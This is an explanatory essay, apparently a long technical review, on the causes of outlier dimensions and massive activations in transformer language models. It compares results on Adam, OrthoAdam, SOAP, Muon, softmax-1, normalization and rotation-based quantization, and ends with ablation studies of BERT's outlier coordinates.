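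Prannay Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, in *From Attention to Activation*, to keep Adam's speed without its tie to the stored coordinates. For each set of weights they draw a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ once and then keep it fixed. At every step they rotate the gradient, run Adam on the result, and rotate the step back:

$$\bar g_t=Qg_t,\qquad \bar s_t=\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,Q^\top\bar s_t,$$

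where $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are Adam's usual averages, computed from $\bar g_t$ instead of $g_t$.

For a given $Q$, OrthoAdam is still Adam in a particular basis, and it still isn't rotation-equivariant. But each set of weights has its own $Q$. If all the layers shared one, they could reinforce each other along its axes, and the outliers would move there. OrthoAdam therefore resembles the model with independent rotations that Elhage and colleagues trained, except that it applies the rotations in the optimizer rather than the network.

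Their second change, softmax-1, deals with attention sinks. It adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, so that a head with scores $z_i$ gives token $i$ the weight

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The 1 in softmax-1's denominator acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If a head gives 100 tokens scores of −7, together they get $0.091/1.091\approx8\%$ of the weight, and no real token has to take the other 92%. In a pair of otherwise identical models, softmax-1 cut the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4% with no loss in performance.

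### One change at a time

Kaul and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. The table gives kurtosis across coordinates, without subtracting 3. The SGD runs took eight times as many steps as the others.

| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | ordinary | 26.9 | 264 | 1,104 |
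| Adam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 245 | 649 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, per-coordinate gains | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230 | 629 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
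| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | ordinary | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, per-coordinate gains | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188 | 515 |

With a single gain and softmax-1, the outliers depend almost entirely on the optimizer. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's squared-gradient average but drops the momentum, still gives 70.5. SGD with momentum gives 5.0 and reaches a lower perplexity than Adam, so the result Caples and Neuhaus found at 12 million parameters holds in a model ten times larger.

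The last three rows are much less favourable to the Adam explanation. Start from the OrthoAdam model with a kurtosis of 3.0. Going back to Adam raises it to 140, going back to ordinary softmax raises it to 323, and going back to per-coordinate gains raises it to 381. With per-coordinate gains, OrthoAdam even did worse than Adam. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the "primary contributor" to the outliers, but by this count the optimizer matters least of the three. (They give no spread between random seeds, so I wouldn't lean on the exact ranking.)

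Per-coordinate gains are a plausible second source of outliers because they scale each stored coordinate separately under any optimizer. If networks use outliers for rescaling, as Qiu and colleagues argue, these gains also make outliers more likely to lie on individual coordinates. The table has no SGD run with per-coordinate gains or ordinary softmax, so it can't show whether SGD would fail in the same way.

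### The first token and the rest

In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, all with a single gain, on 42 billion tokens. They then measured the first token separately from the others.

| Optimizer | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Cases where the first token gets the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | ordinary | 515 | 142 | 53% |
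| Adam | softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Softmax-1 brings the first token down to roughly the level of the other tokens and leaves those unchanged. OrthoAdam does almost the reverse. The 60-million-parameter models show the same pattern. This is good evidence that massive activations and outlier dimensions have partly separate causes, with softmax causing the massive activations and the optimizer causing the outlier dimensions.

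The 323 in the earlier table probably describes the first token, and so reflects massive activations rather than outlier dimensions. In the longer run with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, an average over all 256 tokens of a sequence would be only about 22.

A Llama-style network of the same size is an exception to this pattern. OrthoAdam alone did not reduce its kurtosis, which was 435 on the first token with Adam and 436 with OrthoAdam, and 170 on the other tokens with both. Adding softmax-1 lowered these values to 4 on the first token and 7 on the others. Kaul and colleagues don't explain this exception.

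The first-token result is also hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument for SGD. Softmax acts across tokens, not coordinates, so nothing in a network with a single gain singles out a coordinate. If OrthoAdam's matrices are uniformly random and mix all the directions of the stream, the optimizer doesn't single one out either, because rotating the stream only replaces one random $Q$ with another that is equally likely. The expected kurtosis would then be just under 3 on every token. The measured value on the first token was 446, so some detail of the training must still have favoured the stored coordinates, perhaps the way $Q$ acts on particular weights.

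### Small gradients and full-sized steps

Caples had written that Adam "somehow" aligns features with coordinates. To find out how, Kaul and colleagues examined the weights that write each feed-forward block's output to the residual stream. Whenever a coordinate had unusually large weights, Adam's average squared gradient for those weights was unusually small. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, so they conclude that it can take disproportionately large steps on those weights.

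The causation could also run the other way, because normalization shrinks the gradient of a coordinate that is already large. Let $q$ be the gradient at the output of an RMSNorm with its gain set to 1, and let $\hat x=x/\|x\|$. The gradient at the input is

$$\frac{q-(\hat x\cdot q)\,\hat x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of $q$ that would only change the vector's length. If $q$ points in a random direction and one coordinate makes up a share $r$ of the length, that coordinate's gradient is typically $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as the others', or a tenth as large at $r^2=0.99$. SGD would nearly stop changing the coordinate, but Adam divides by a running average of the coordinate's gradient size, which is also small, so it keeps taking full-sized steps. This would form a feedback loop that needs both Adam and normalization, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

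Adam's $\varepsilon$ provides some indirect support. A larger $\varepsilon$ limits the steps of weights with small gradients, and raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced outliers in 130-million-parameter models studied by He and colleagues. Gradient sizes in Kaul and colleagues' model are roughly consistent with this result. The squared-gradient averages for one coordinate mostly summed to between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ over about 3,000 weights, which makes a typical $\sqrt{\hat v}$ around $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. An $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is negligible beside that, but $10^{-5}$ is not.

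### Keeping Adam and removing normalization

He et al. also showed that a network can avoid most outliers while training with Adam. They first tried several kinds of normalization, including RMSNorm with no gain, and found outliers with every one. They then removed the normalization before the attention and feed-forward sublayers. Their replacement design, the Outlier Protected block, multiplies each sublayer's output by a small factor to keep the residual stream from growing, and normalizes the queries and keys so that attention doesn't concentrate on single tokens.

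At 1.2 billion parameters, this network matched the standard network's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis stayed below about 20, while the standard network's peaked above 1,000 in one layer. At 7 billion parameters, after a short run of 6 billion tokens, its kurtosis was below 10 and the standard network's was above 600. These kurtosis values use He and colleagues' measure, which has a baseline of 1.

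They then combined architectures and optimizers in 125-million-parameter models. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$.

| Training change | Standard network with LayerNorm | With gated attention | Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
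| Peak learning rate 0.001 instead of 0.0004 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-8}$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

SOAP is a useful test because it keeps Adam's separate step sizes. It rotates each gradient matrix into axes calculated from past gradients, applies Adam there, and rotates back. If we rotate the weights, those axes rotate with them, so SOAP is rotation-equivariant in principle. In the standard network, it cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Adaptive steps therefore produce outlier coordinates mainly when the optimizer calculates them in the basis in which the weights are stored.

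He et al. attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalization before each block and an optimizer that scales each stored coordinate separately. This explanation fits the table better than Adam alone does. The gated-attention column is an exception, since SOAP did no better there than a larger $\varepsilon$.

### Similar tokens and long vectors

A high kurtosis can come from a large direction that happens to lie on a coordinate, so it is worth asking whether Adam affects the direction's size as well. He and colleagues derive an identity that separates the two. Put the activations of $n$ tokens in the rows of a matrix $X$, scaled so that their mean square is 1. Then

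$$n^2d\,K_{\text{RMS}}+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{s,t}(XX^\top)_{st}^2.$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are to each other, and a rotation doesn't change it. The left side is the same total, split between kurtosis and correlations among coordinates. In the artificial stream with an offset of 30, the average similarity between tokens is $900/1900\approx0.47$, and $0.47^2\times1000$ gives almost all of the kurtosis of 225. If the offset lies along a random direction instead, the similarity stays at 0.47, but correlations make up almost all of the total and kurtosis falls to about 1.

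In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter network, the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8. That corresponds to a value of about 2 for Simon and colleagues' ratio $\gamma$, so the shared component was larger than everything that varied between tokens. He and colleagues argue that poor "signal propagation", in which a deep network makes its tokens too alike, encourages outliers. The identity alone can't establish that similarity leads to outliers, since a large constant coordinate also makes tokens alike. But scaling down each block's output made tokens less similar and reduced outliers, which is better evidence. He and colleagues also note that the link depends on whether the optimizer scales stored coordinates separately. One would expect this if other optimizers can leave a large shared direction spread over many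 coordinates.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) offer more direct evidence that Adam affects the size of massive activations. They measured the length of the first token's vector, which no rotation can change. They trained small transformers on a toy language of 64 symbols. Each symbol usually depended only on the previous one, but after any of three trigger symbols the model had to copy the symbol before the trigger. Attention is useful only at the triggers, so the heads need a way to do nothing elsewhere.

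In three-layer models, the first token's vector grew steadily longer throughout training with Adam but not with SGD. The attention sinks remained with SGD. Replacing softmax attention with ReLU attention removed both the growth and the sinks. Guo and colleagues saw the same steady growth in OLMo-7B, an open language model with public training checkpoints.

A possible reason comes from their simplified model, in which the sink's attention score grows only as $\tfrac12\log t$ under plain gradient descent because the gradient shrinks as the sink gets stronger. Adam scales shrinking gradients back up, so a quantity whose growth would slow under SGD could keep growing at a steady rate. This would happen in any basis, which may be why the first token's largest activation still reached 4,285 under OrthoAdam, compared with 7,018 under Adam.

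The evidence on outlier dimensions is weaker. In Kaul and colleagues' first table, OrthoAdam cut the largest activation from 432 under Adam to 43.5. Much of that drop could come from spreading the vector over more coordinates rather than shrinking it. The vector's length was at least 432 under Adam, and a Gaussian-looking vector of 768 entries with a maximum of 43.5 has a length of roughly 260 to 360, depending on whether the maximum is over one token or a whole sequence. By the same estimate, SGD's maximum of 17.8 implies a length of about 150 at most. These comparisons are rough, because normalization lets a network change the overall scale of its residual stream with little effect on the output.

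### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, makes it possible to test the Adam explanation at a larger scale. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a version of it to train its large open model Kimi K2. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix rather than a list of numbers. It averages the gradients over time, as momentum does, and writes the result as a singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. Muon then sets all the strengths to 1:

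$$G=U\Sigma V^\top\;\mapsto\;UV^\top.$$

If we rotate the stream and the block's internal space by orthogonal matrices $P$ and $R$, the gradient becomes $PGR^\top=(PU)\Sigma(RV)^\top$, and Muon's step becomes

$$(PU)(RV)^\top=P\,(UV^\top)\,R^\top,$$

which is the old step, rotated. Muon is therefore rotation-equivariant. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, it is one end of a family of updates $U\Sigma^pV^\top$, with Muon at $p=0$ and SGD with momentum at $p=1$. The same calculation works for every $p$.

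On the first training step with a single token, the gradient $\delta h^\top$ has only one nonzero singular value, so Muon steps along $\delta h^\top/(\|\delta\|\|h\|)$ and moves the residual stream exactly along $\delta$. Adam would replace both $\delta$ and $h$ with their signs.

Most "Muon-trained" models also use Adam. Muon works on matrices, so vectors such as the per-coordinate gains are usually trained with Adam. Adam is also usually used for the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into predictions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that using Muon on the embeddings slowed training by a further 6% (*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*).

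They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and reported excess kurtosis:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, a single gain and embedding projections | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam almost everywhere barely reduced the outliers as long as Adam still trained the embeddings. Even when Muon trained the embeddings, kurtosis stayed at 361 in a network with per-coordinate gains. This agrees with the OrthoAdam results, in which those gains were enough to keep kurtosis high.

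The method in the last row gives all coordinates a single gain and puts a learned matrix between each embedding table and the stream. Adam can still favour the table's coordinates, but the matrix mixes them before they reach the stream. With only one of these changes, excess kurtosis was still 67 or 703, depending on which was made. With both, a model trained on a trillion tokens remained free of outliers, and training took about 2% longer than with Adam.

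Park and colleagues kept ordinary softmax, and their model still had attention sinks. Its kurtosis was near zero, as the symmetry argument predicts. This suggests that softmax alone didn't cause the high first-token kurtosis under OrthoAdam.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies have found different effects from using a single gain. Kaul and colleagues found that it lowered kurtosis by about 40%, while Elhage and colleagues found tails as heavy as before or slightly heavier. He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis with no gain. Differences in measurement and softmax may explain part of this. He and colleagues pool over tokens first, so a few massive activations can dominate their figure, and they used ordinary softmax, which encourages those activations. Kaul and colleagues used softmax-1, which suppresses them.

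Training length also matters. The OrthoAdam model with a kurtosis of 3.0 was trained on only 5 billion tokens. After 42 billion, the same design reached a kurtosis of 7 on most tokens and 10 on the first token. The larger models, with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, stayed near 3, so longer training doesn't always bring outliers back. But a short run can understate the outliers a method leaves.

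Kurtosis across coordinates can't exceed roughly the number of coordinates, which makes it hard to compare models of different widths. In Kaul and colleagues' models trained with Adam and ordinary softmax, first-token kurtosis rose from 314 at 60 million parameters to 1,657 at 1.4 billion. As a share of the maximum for each width, it rose from 62% to 81%, so most of the fivefold growth comes from the larger model's higher maximum.

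In *Beyond Outliers*, the largest comparison of optimizers, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers. They divided the largest activation in each token's vector by the median, and found the lowest ratios with Muon and the highest with Shampoo, the optimizer from which SOAP takes its axes. The Shampoo result conflicts with that of He and colleagues, who found few outliers with a close relative of Shampoo. But Vlassis and colleagues measured only the end of the network, just before the output table, where He and colleagues found that even removing normalization made little difference. Higher learning rates also gave higher ratios for every optimizer, so comparing optimizers at their best learning rates mixes the effect of the optimizer with that of the learning rate.

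Their results also suggest that accuracy after rounding is a poor way to judge outliers. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to the same loss, then rounded them to 4 bits. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.9 with Shampoo, 62.5 with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and 47.8 with Muon, despite Muon's low ratios. Vlassis and colleagues attribute this to how rounding errors build up from layer to layer, which measuring outliers in one layer can't capture.

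Fine-tuning experiments give even less information about where outliers come from. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon with Adam for training small additions to an existing model and finds slightly lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks. Both versions got most of their weights from the same earlier training, so they started with any outliers that training had created.

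## Does the choice of basis matter to the model or to its training?

"Rotation invariance" can mean three things for a transformer: that a finished model computes the same function after its residual stream is rotated, if the weights change to match; that an architecture can express the same set of functions in any basis; or that training reaches an equally good model in any basis. The first two claims follow from algebra, with small qualifications. The third depends on the optimizer, and for Adam it holds only for some rotations.

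### Rotating a finished model

Engineers rotate finished models to make them easier to quantize (store at low precision). A common 4-bit scheme takes one token's activations, divides them by a seventh of the largest magnitude, and rounds to whole numbers from −7 to 7. In the artificial stream with an offset of 30 in one coordinate, the rounding step is about 4.3, so about 97% of the ordinary entries round to zero. After a random rotation, the largest entry is about 4.7, so only about 19% round to zero.

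*QuaRot* folds the gains into the weights before rotating. A very small gain, like those Qiu and colleagues found, normally shrinks an outlier before it reaches the weight matrix. After folding, the outlier remains at full size in the activations that need rounding, and the rotation has to spread it out.

QuaRot rotates with a Hadamard matrix with random sign flips. Every entry is $\pm1/\sqrt d$, so each old coordinate contributes equally to every new one (*MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, 2026). The entries of a random orthogonal matrix vary in size, which leaves some peaks. That may be why LLaMA2-7B's perplexity at 4 bits was 6.10 with Hadamard matrices and 7.45 with random orthogonal ones, compared with 5.47 at full precision.

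A random rotation shrinks the outliers a lot. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the kurtosis of the activation entries in LLaMA-2 7B, on the scale where a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. It was above 200 in many layers before the rotation and about 3 in every layer afterwards.

The loss in accuracy depends on the model and the precision. With QuaRot at 4 bits, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 65.6 for LLaMA2-7B and from 77.1 to 76.0 for LLaMA2-70B. At 8 bits there was no measurable loss. LLaMA3-70B lost much more at 4 bits, falling from 79.9 to 69.2. All of these losses come from rounding, because the rotated model is equivalent to the original before it is rounded.

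The choice of rotation also matters when a model is rounded to low precision. Rounding treats each coordinate separately, much as Adam does, so it can affect otherwise equivalent models differently. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B at 4 bits, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy. They then learned a rotation while keeping the weights fixed, which brought the 4-bit model's average accuracy to 64.0, compared with 66.9 at full precision.

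*KurTail* (2025) learns the rotation that directly minimizes kurtosis. But rotation can raise kurtosis where it starts out low. *Rotate, Clip, and Partition* (2025) found that rotation raised the mean kurtosis of small groups of weights from near 1 to near 3.75, which makes 2-bit weights harder to use. *OptRot* (2025) found that rotations that reduced outliers in the weights made 4-bit activations worse.

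Rotating the input to the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block would change what the model computes, because the function acts on each hidden unit separately. QuaRot rotates the hidden activations only after that function, while the model is running. Massive outliers concentrate at this point, and *SignRot* (2026) treats them as a remaining weakness of random Hadamard matrices. It chooses the signs in the matrix from a single pass over sample data rather than at random. Rotating in smaller blocks saves computation, and *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) matched full rotation with blocks of 128 or more coordinates.

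### What the architecture can express

An RMSNorm transformer can compute any function in its repertoire with the residual stream rotated any way we like, because the rotated weight matrices are also valid weights for the architecture. Per-coordinate gains don't prevent this, because they can be folded into the weight matrices and set to 1.

There are two exceptions. A rotated LayerNorm network generally needs RMSNorm instead, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. And if a model uses one table for both its input and output embeddings, folding the final gain into the output embeddings means it needs two separate tables.

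Low precision breaks the equivalence between bases. A rotated grid of 4-bit weights does not match the original grid, so the functions a 4-bit network can express depend on the basis.

### Running Adam in a rotated basis

A change of basis makes no difference to training with SGD or Muon, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves the same for Shampoo on convolution kernels. The paper also shows that Adam's steps stop depending on the basis when gradients stay far below $\varepsilon$, because the denominator is then nearly the same for every weight. This fits He and colleagues' finding that a larger $\varepsilon$ reduced outliers.

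With ordinary settings, Adam's result depends on the basis. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient, then rotates the resulting step back. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to running Adam in a rotated basis. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 this way, varying which weights the rotation mixed together.

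| Rotation | Weights it mixes | Effect on GPT-2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | those leading into the same neuron | none, or slightly better |
| Input-wise | those leaving the same neuron | slower |
| Layer-wise | all those in one matrix | slower still |
| Global | all those in the network | 16% slower |
| SVD | rows with rows and columns with columns, along the gradient's main axes | faster |

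A small vision transformer trained 96% more slowly under the global rotation, while the training speed of ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention, barely changed. The SVD rotation follows the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, which Maes and colleagues recomputed every few hundred steps. Adam did better with this rotation than in the stored basis, so the stored basis, though better for Adam than a random one, is not the best available.

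Maes and colleagues also rotated one type of layer at a time. Rotating the embeddings did the most harm, and they suspect this is because some tokens are much more common than others. A rare token's weights usually have small gradients, which Adam scales up separately from those of common tokens. Adam can't do this when the rotation mixes the weights of different tokens. When the rotation mixed only weights within each token, the harm was no longer noticeable.

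### Why coordinate-wise steps can suit a loss

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, offer a more general explanation. Adam's steps resemble sign steps, which move every weight by the same amount $\eta$. If $s$ lists the signs of the gradient $g$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, then

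$$L(\theta-\eta s)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\sum_i|g_i|+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}s_is_j.$$

The last term is the loss added by curvature, and it can't exceed $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}|H_{ij}|$. This sum depends on the basis. Suppose a loss with 1,000 weights curves in only one direction, with curvature 1. If that direction lies along a single weight, $H$ has one nonzero entry and the sum is 1. If the direction is spread evenly over all the weights, $H$ has a million entries of size 0.001 and the sum is 1,000.

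A sign step moves only $\eta$ along a steep direction that lines up with one weight, but it can move about $32\eta$ along one spread over all 1,000 weights. Adam can therefore safely take larger steps when the steepness is confined to a few individual weights. The "ℓ∞" in the title means measuring a step by its largest entry.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the choice of basis affects training, using a simple quadratic loss with 1,000 weights. After 100 steps, Adam reached a loss of 0.00002 in the original basis and 0.00254 in the most strongly rotated one. AdaSGD, which uses one second-moment average for all the weights, reached 0.00405 in every basis.

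They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a rotation across all its weights. Adam in the rotated basis did much worse than ordinary Adam, and also worse than AdaSGD. Their estimate of the Hessian sum, scaled for model size, was 2.35 for ordinary Adam and 14.37 for rotated Adam. The corresponding quantity for AdaSGD was 4.24, so smaller values went with faster training.

This account is incomplete. On the quadratic loss, the theory's bounds favoured AdaSGD over the most strongly rotated Adam, but the rotated Adam still did better with the usual momentum settings. Maes and colleagues found that the Hessian sum rose under global rotation and fell under SVD rotation, as the theory requires, but it also rose under output-wise rotation, which did no harm. The Hessian sum therefore helps explain why global rotation hurts Adam, but it doesn't identify which rotations are safe.

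### Why rotating the stream costs so little

These slowdowns seem to conflict with the rotated training runs of Elhage and colleagues, which matched their baseline, and with OrthoAdam, which performed nearly as well as Adam. Differences in which weights each experiment mixed explain much of the apparent conflict.

Let $S$ be the change to all the weights that rotates the stream consistently throughout the network, so that $L(S\theta)=L(\theta)$. Running Adam in the basis rotated by $S$, starting from weights $\theta_0$, is the same as running ordinary Adam from $S\theta_0$. With a single gain and Gaussian starting weights, $S\theta_0$ and $\theta_0$ are equally likely starting points, so a consistent rotation of the stream can't slow Adam down on average, even though Adam depends on the basis. This guarantee doesn't extend to the global rotations in the other experiments, because they combine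 weights from unrelated parts of the network and change the loss function that Adam minimizes.

This argument doesn't cover separate rotations for different blocks, but results from Maes and colleagues offer some evidence about them. Rotating the stream mixes a reading matrix's weights within each neuron, which is an output-wise rotation. In an embedding table, it mixes weights within each token. Maes and colleagues tested the first kind across the network and the second on the embeddings, and both were harmless.

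The evidence is less clear for writing matrices. Rotating the stream mixes the weights that leave each hidden unit. This is an input-wise rotation, and input-wise rotations did slow training. But those runs also rotated the reading matrices, where the same operation mixes different neurons. The independent rotations that Elhage and colleagues built into each block avoid this problem because they mixed only stream coordinates, on both the reading and the writing side. They didn't make the loss worse.

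OrthoAdam is harder to classify. *From Attention to Activation* describes an algorithm that flattens each set of weights into one long vector and rotates the whole vector, which would be a layer-wise rotation. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, the rotation matrix would have more than five trillion entries, so the code presumably uses a method that needs less memory.

The experiments also measure slowdown differently. Maes and colleagues report extra training time, while Kaul and colleagues report perplexity. Between 40,000 and 320,000 training steps, the perplexity of OrthoAdam's 130-million-parameter GPT-2 fell from 26.8 to 22.8. At that average rate, 16% more steps would improve perplexity by only about 0.3. In the longer runs, OrthoAdam's final perplexity was 0.1 or 0.2 higher than Adam's with the same softmax. If that gap isn't just variation between runs, closing it would take roughly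 6% to 12% more steps. So OrthoAdam may well slow training somewhat with little effect on perplexity.

The explanation that fits best is that Adam benefits from separate step sizes for different tokens, neurons and layers, but hardly at all from separate step sizes for different coordinates of the residual stream. If so, one part of Adam's basis dependence speeds up training, and a different part puts outliers on coordinates. This would also explain how SOAP could reduce outliers in a standard network while improving perplexity. These experiments contradict the idea that transformers train well *because* their features line up with the stream's coordinates, at least in models of the sizes tested.

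Training can find different solutions that perform equally well. In Singh's pairs of equivalent transformers, the products of the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, differed by 56% after training with Adam. In a separate experiment, Singh trained pairs of small add-on matrices for a language model in the same way, and their losses on new text differed by less than 0.001 nats. In simpler settings, the basis can also affect the quality of the solution. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) gives a classification problem in which rotating the data by almost any angle leaves Adam with a worse decision boundary than gradient descent finds.

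### What rotation can reveal about meaning

A compensated rotation preserves projections, so every feature keeps the same values on the same tokens. Rotation can't change whether a direction is meaningful, so the success of rotation-based quantization isn't evidence that outliers are artifacts.

A rotated model still has the large component that caused the outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, a Hadamard rotation turns a massive activation of 2,622 into about 41 in each of 4,096 coordinates. That is well below the cap of 100 at which Qiu and colleagues' baseline failed to train. But rotation, unlike clipping, preserves the vector's length, so normalization still divides by the same number.

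Training in rotated bases suggests that it doesn't matter to the model which coordinates hold the large values, but the direction could still carry information. Kaul and colleagues hypothesize that the outlier coordinates "do not correspond to any meaningful feature", partly because the same ones are large on every input. But the value of a coordinate that is large on every token can still vary with the text.

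## Do the fixed outlier dimensions carry information about the text?

The value of an outlier dimension at token $t$ is an average over tokens plus a deviation:

$$x_{t,i}=m_i+\delta_{t,i}.$$

Only the deviation $\delta_{t,i}$ can distinguish one text from another, so any test of Kaul and colleagues' hypothesis has to examine it.

Much of the size of these dimensions seems to come from their average value across tokens. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) identifies this average as the main source of activation outliers, and finds that subtracting it makes the activations much more Gaussian. A Gaussian coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 6 in magnitude on about two tokens in a billion if its average is 0, but on 16% of tokens if its average is 5.

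A constant value can still hold information about the language as a whole, such as which words are common. So when a study finds information in an outlier dimension, we need to know whether it is in the dimension's average value or in the deviations from that average.

### Removing two coordinates from BERT

Early evidence that outlier dimensions matter came from BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT applies LayerNorm after each block, so LayerNorm's output is the residual stream itself. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base had unusually large LayerNorm gains and offsets in many layers. They set these gains and offsets to zero in all 12 layers, changing only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while removing random pairs of coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In a copy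 fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the two outlier coordinates lowered accuracy by 28 points.

Removing the coordinates before fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the model could evidently learn the task without them. This is weak evidence about what pretraining had stored in them, because even a randomly initialized BERT learns such tasks fairly well, as Kovaleva and colleagues note.

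*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the deviation depends on the text. The magnitudes of coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with how common the current token was in the training data, much more strongly than those of random coordinates did. The correlation was highest in the early layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381. Removing both coordinates also erased the attention pattern in which most tokens attend to separators and punctuation, so some of the damage may come from losing these attention sinks.

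To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models, each on a different version of the text, and removed each model's most damaging outlier. Removal lowered MNLI accuracy by 12.7 points in the model trained on ordinary sentences and by 31.8 points in the model trained with about a tenth as many separator tokens. In the model trained on text where many common words were randomly replaced with rare ones, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

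The last result supports the frequency explanation, although Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference could be because that model was worse to begin with. The second result counts against their suggestion that frequent separators contribute to the outliers, because making separators rarer left the model more dependent on its outlier. They also found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and suggested that small vocabularies were the reason. But Simon and colleagues measured a $\gamma$ of about 8 in one layer of ESM3, a newer protein model, so large constant offsets can also occur outside text models.

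### Removal can hurt without any loss of information

Setting a coordinate to zero removes its average as well as its deviation, which can change how normalization scales the other coordinates. In the artificial stream with an offset of 30 in one of 1,000 coordinates, each token's RMS is about 1.38. Zeroing that coordinate lowers the RMS to 1, so RMSNorm makes every other coordinate 38% larger. A network trained with the offset could fail on these unfamiliar inputs, even though the coordinate held only a constant and noise. Zeroing randomly chosen coordinates is a poor control for this effect, because removing an ordinary coordinate hardly changes the RMS.

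A better control is to replace a coordinate with its average, as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations, because this removes the coordinate's variation but roughly preserves its scale. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141, so the test removed fluctuations hundreds of times larger than a typical activation without hurting the model's performance.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

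| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Setting the activations to zero caused anything from no damage to total damage, while replacing them with their averages was harmless in all five models. So the damage from zeroing is a very poor guide to how much information an activation carries. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would break.

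These experiments concern massive activations. For outlier dimensions, both BERT studies used random coordinates as the control. Their results show that BERT depends on something in coordinates 308 and 381, but not that it depends on how their values vary.

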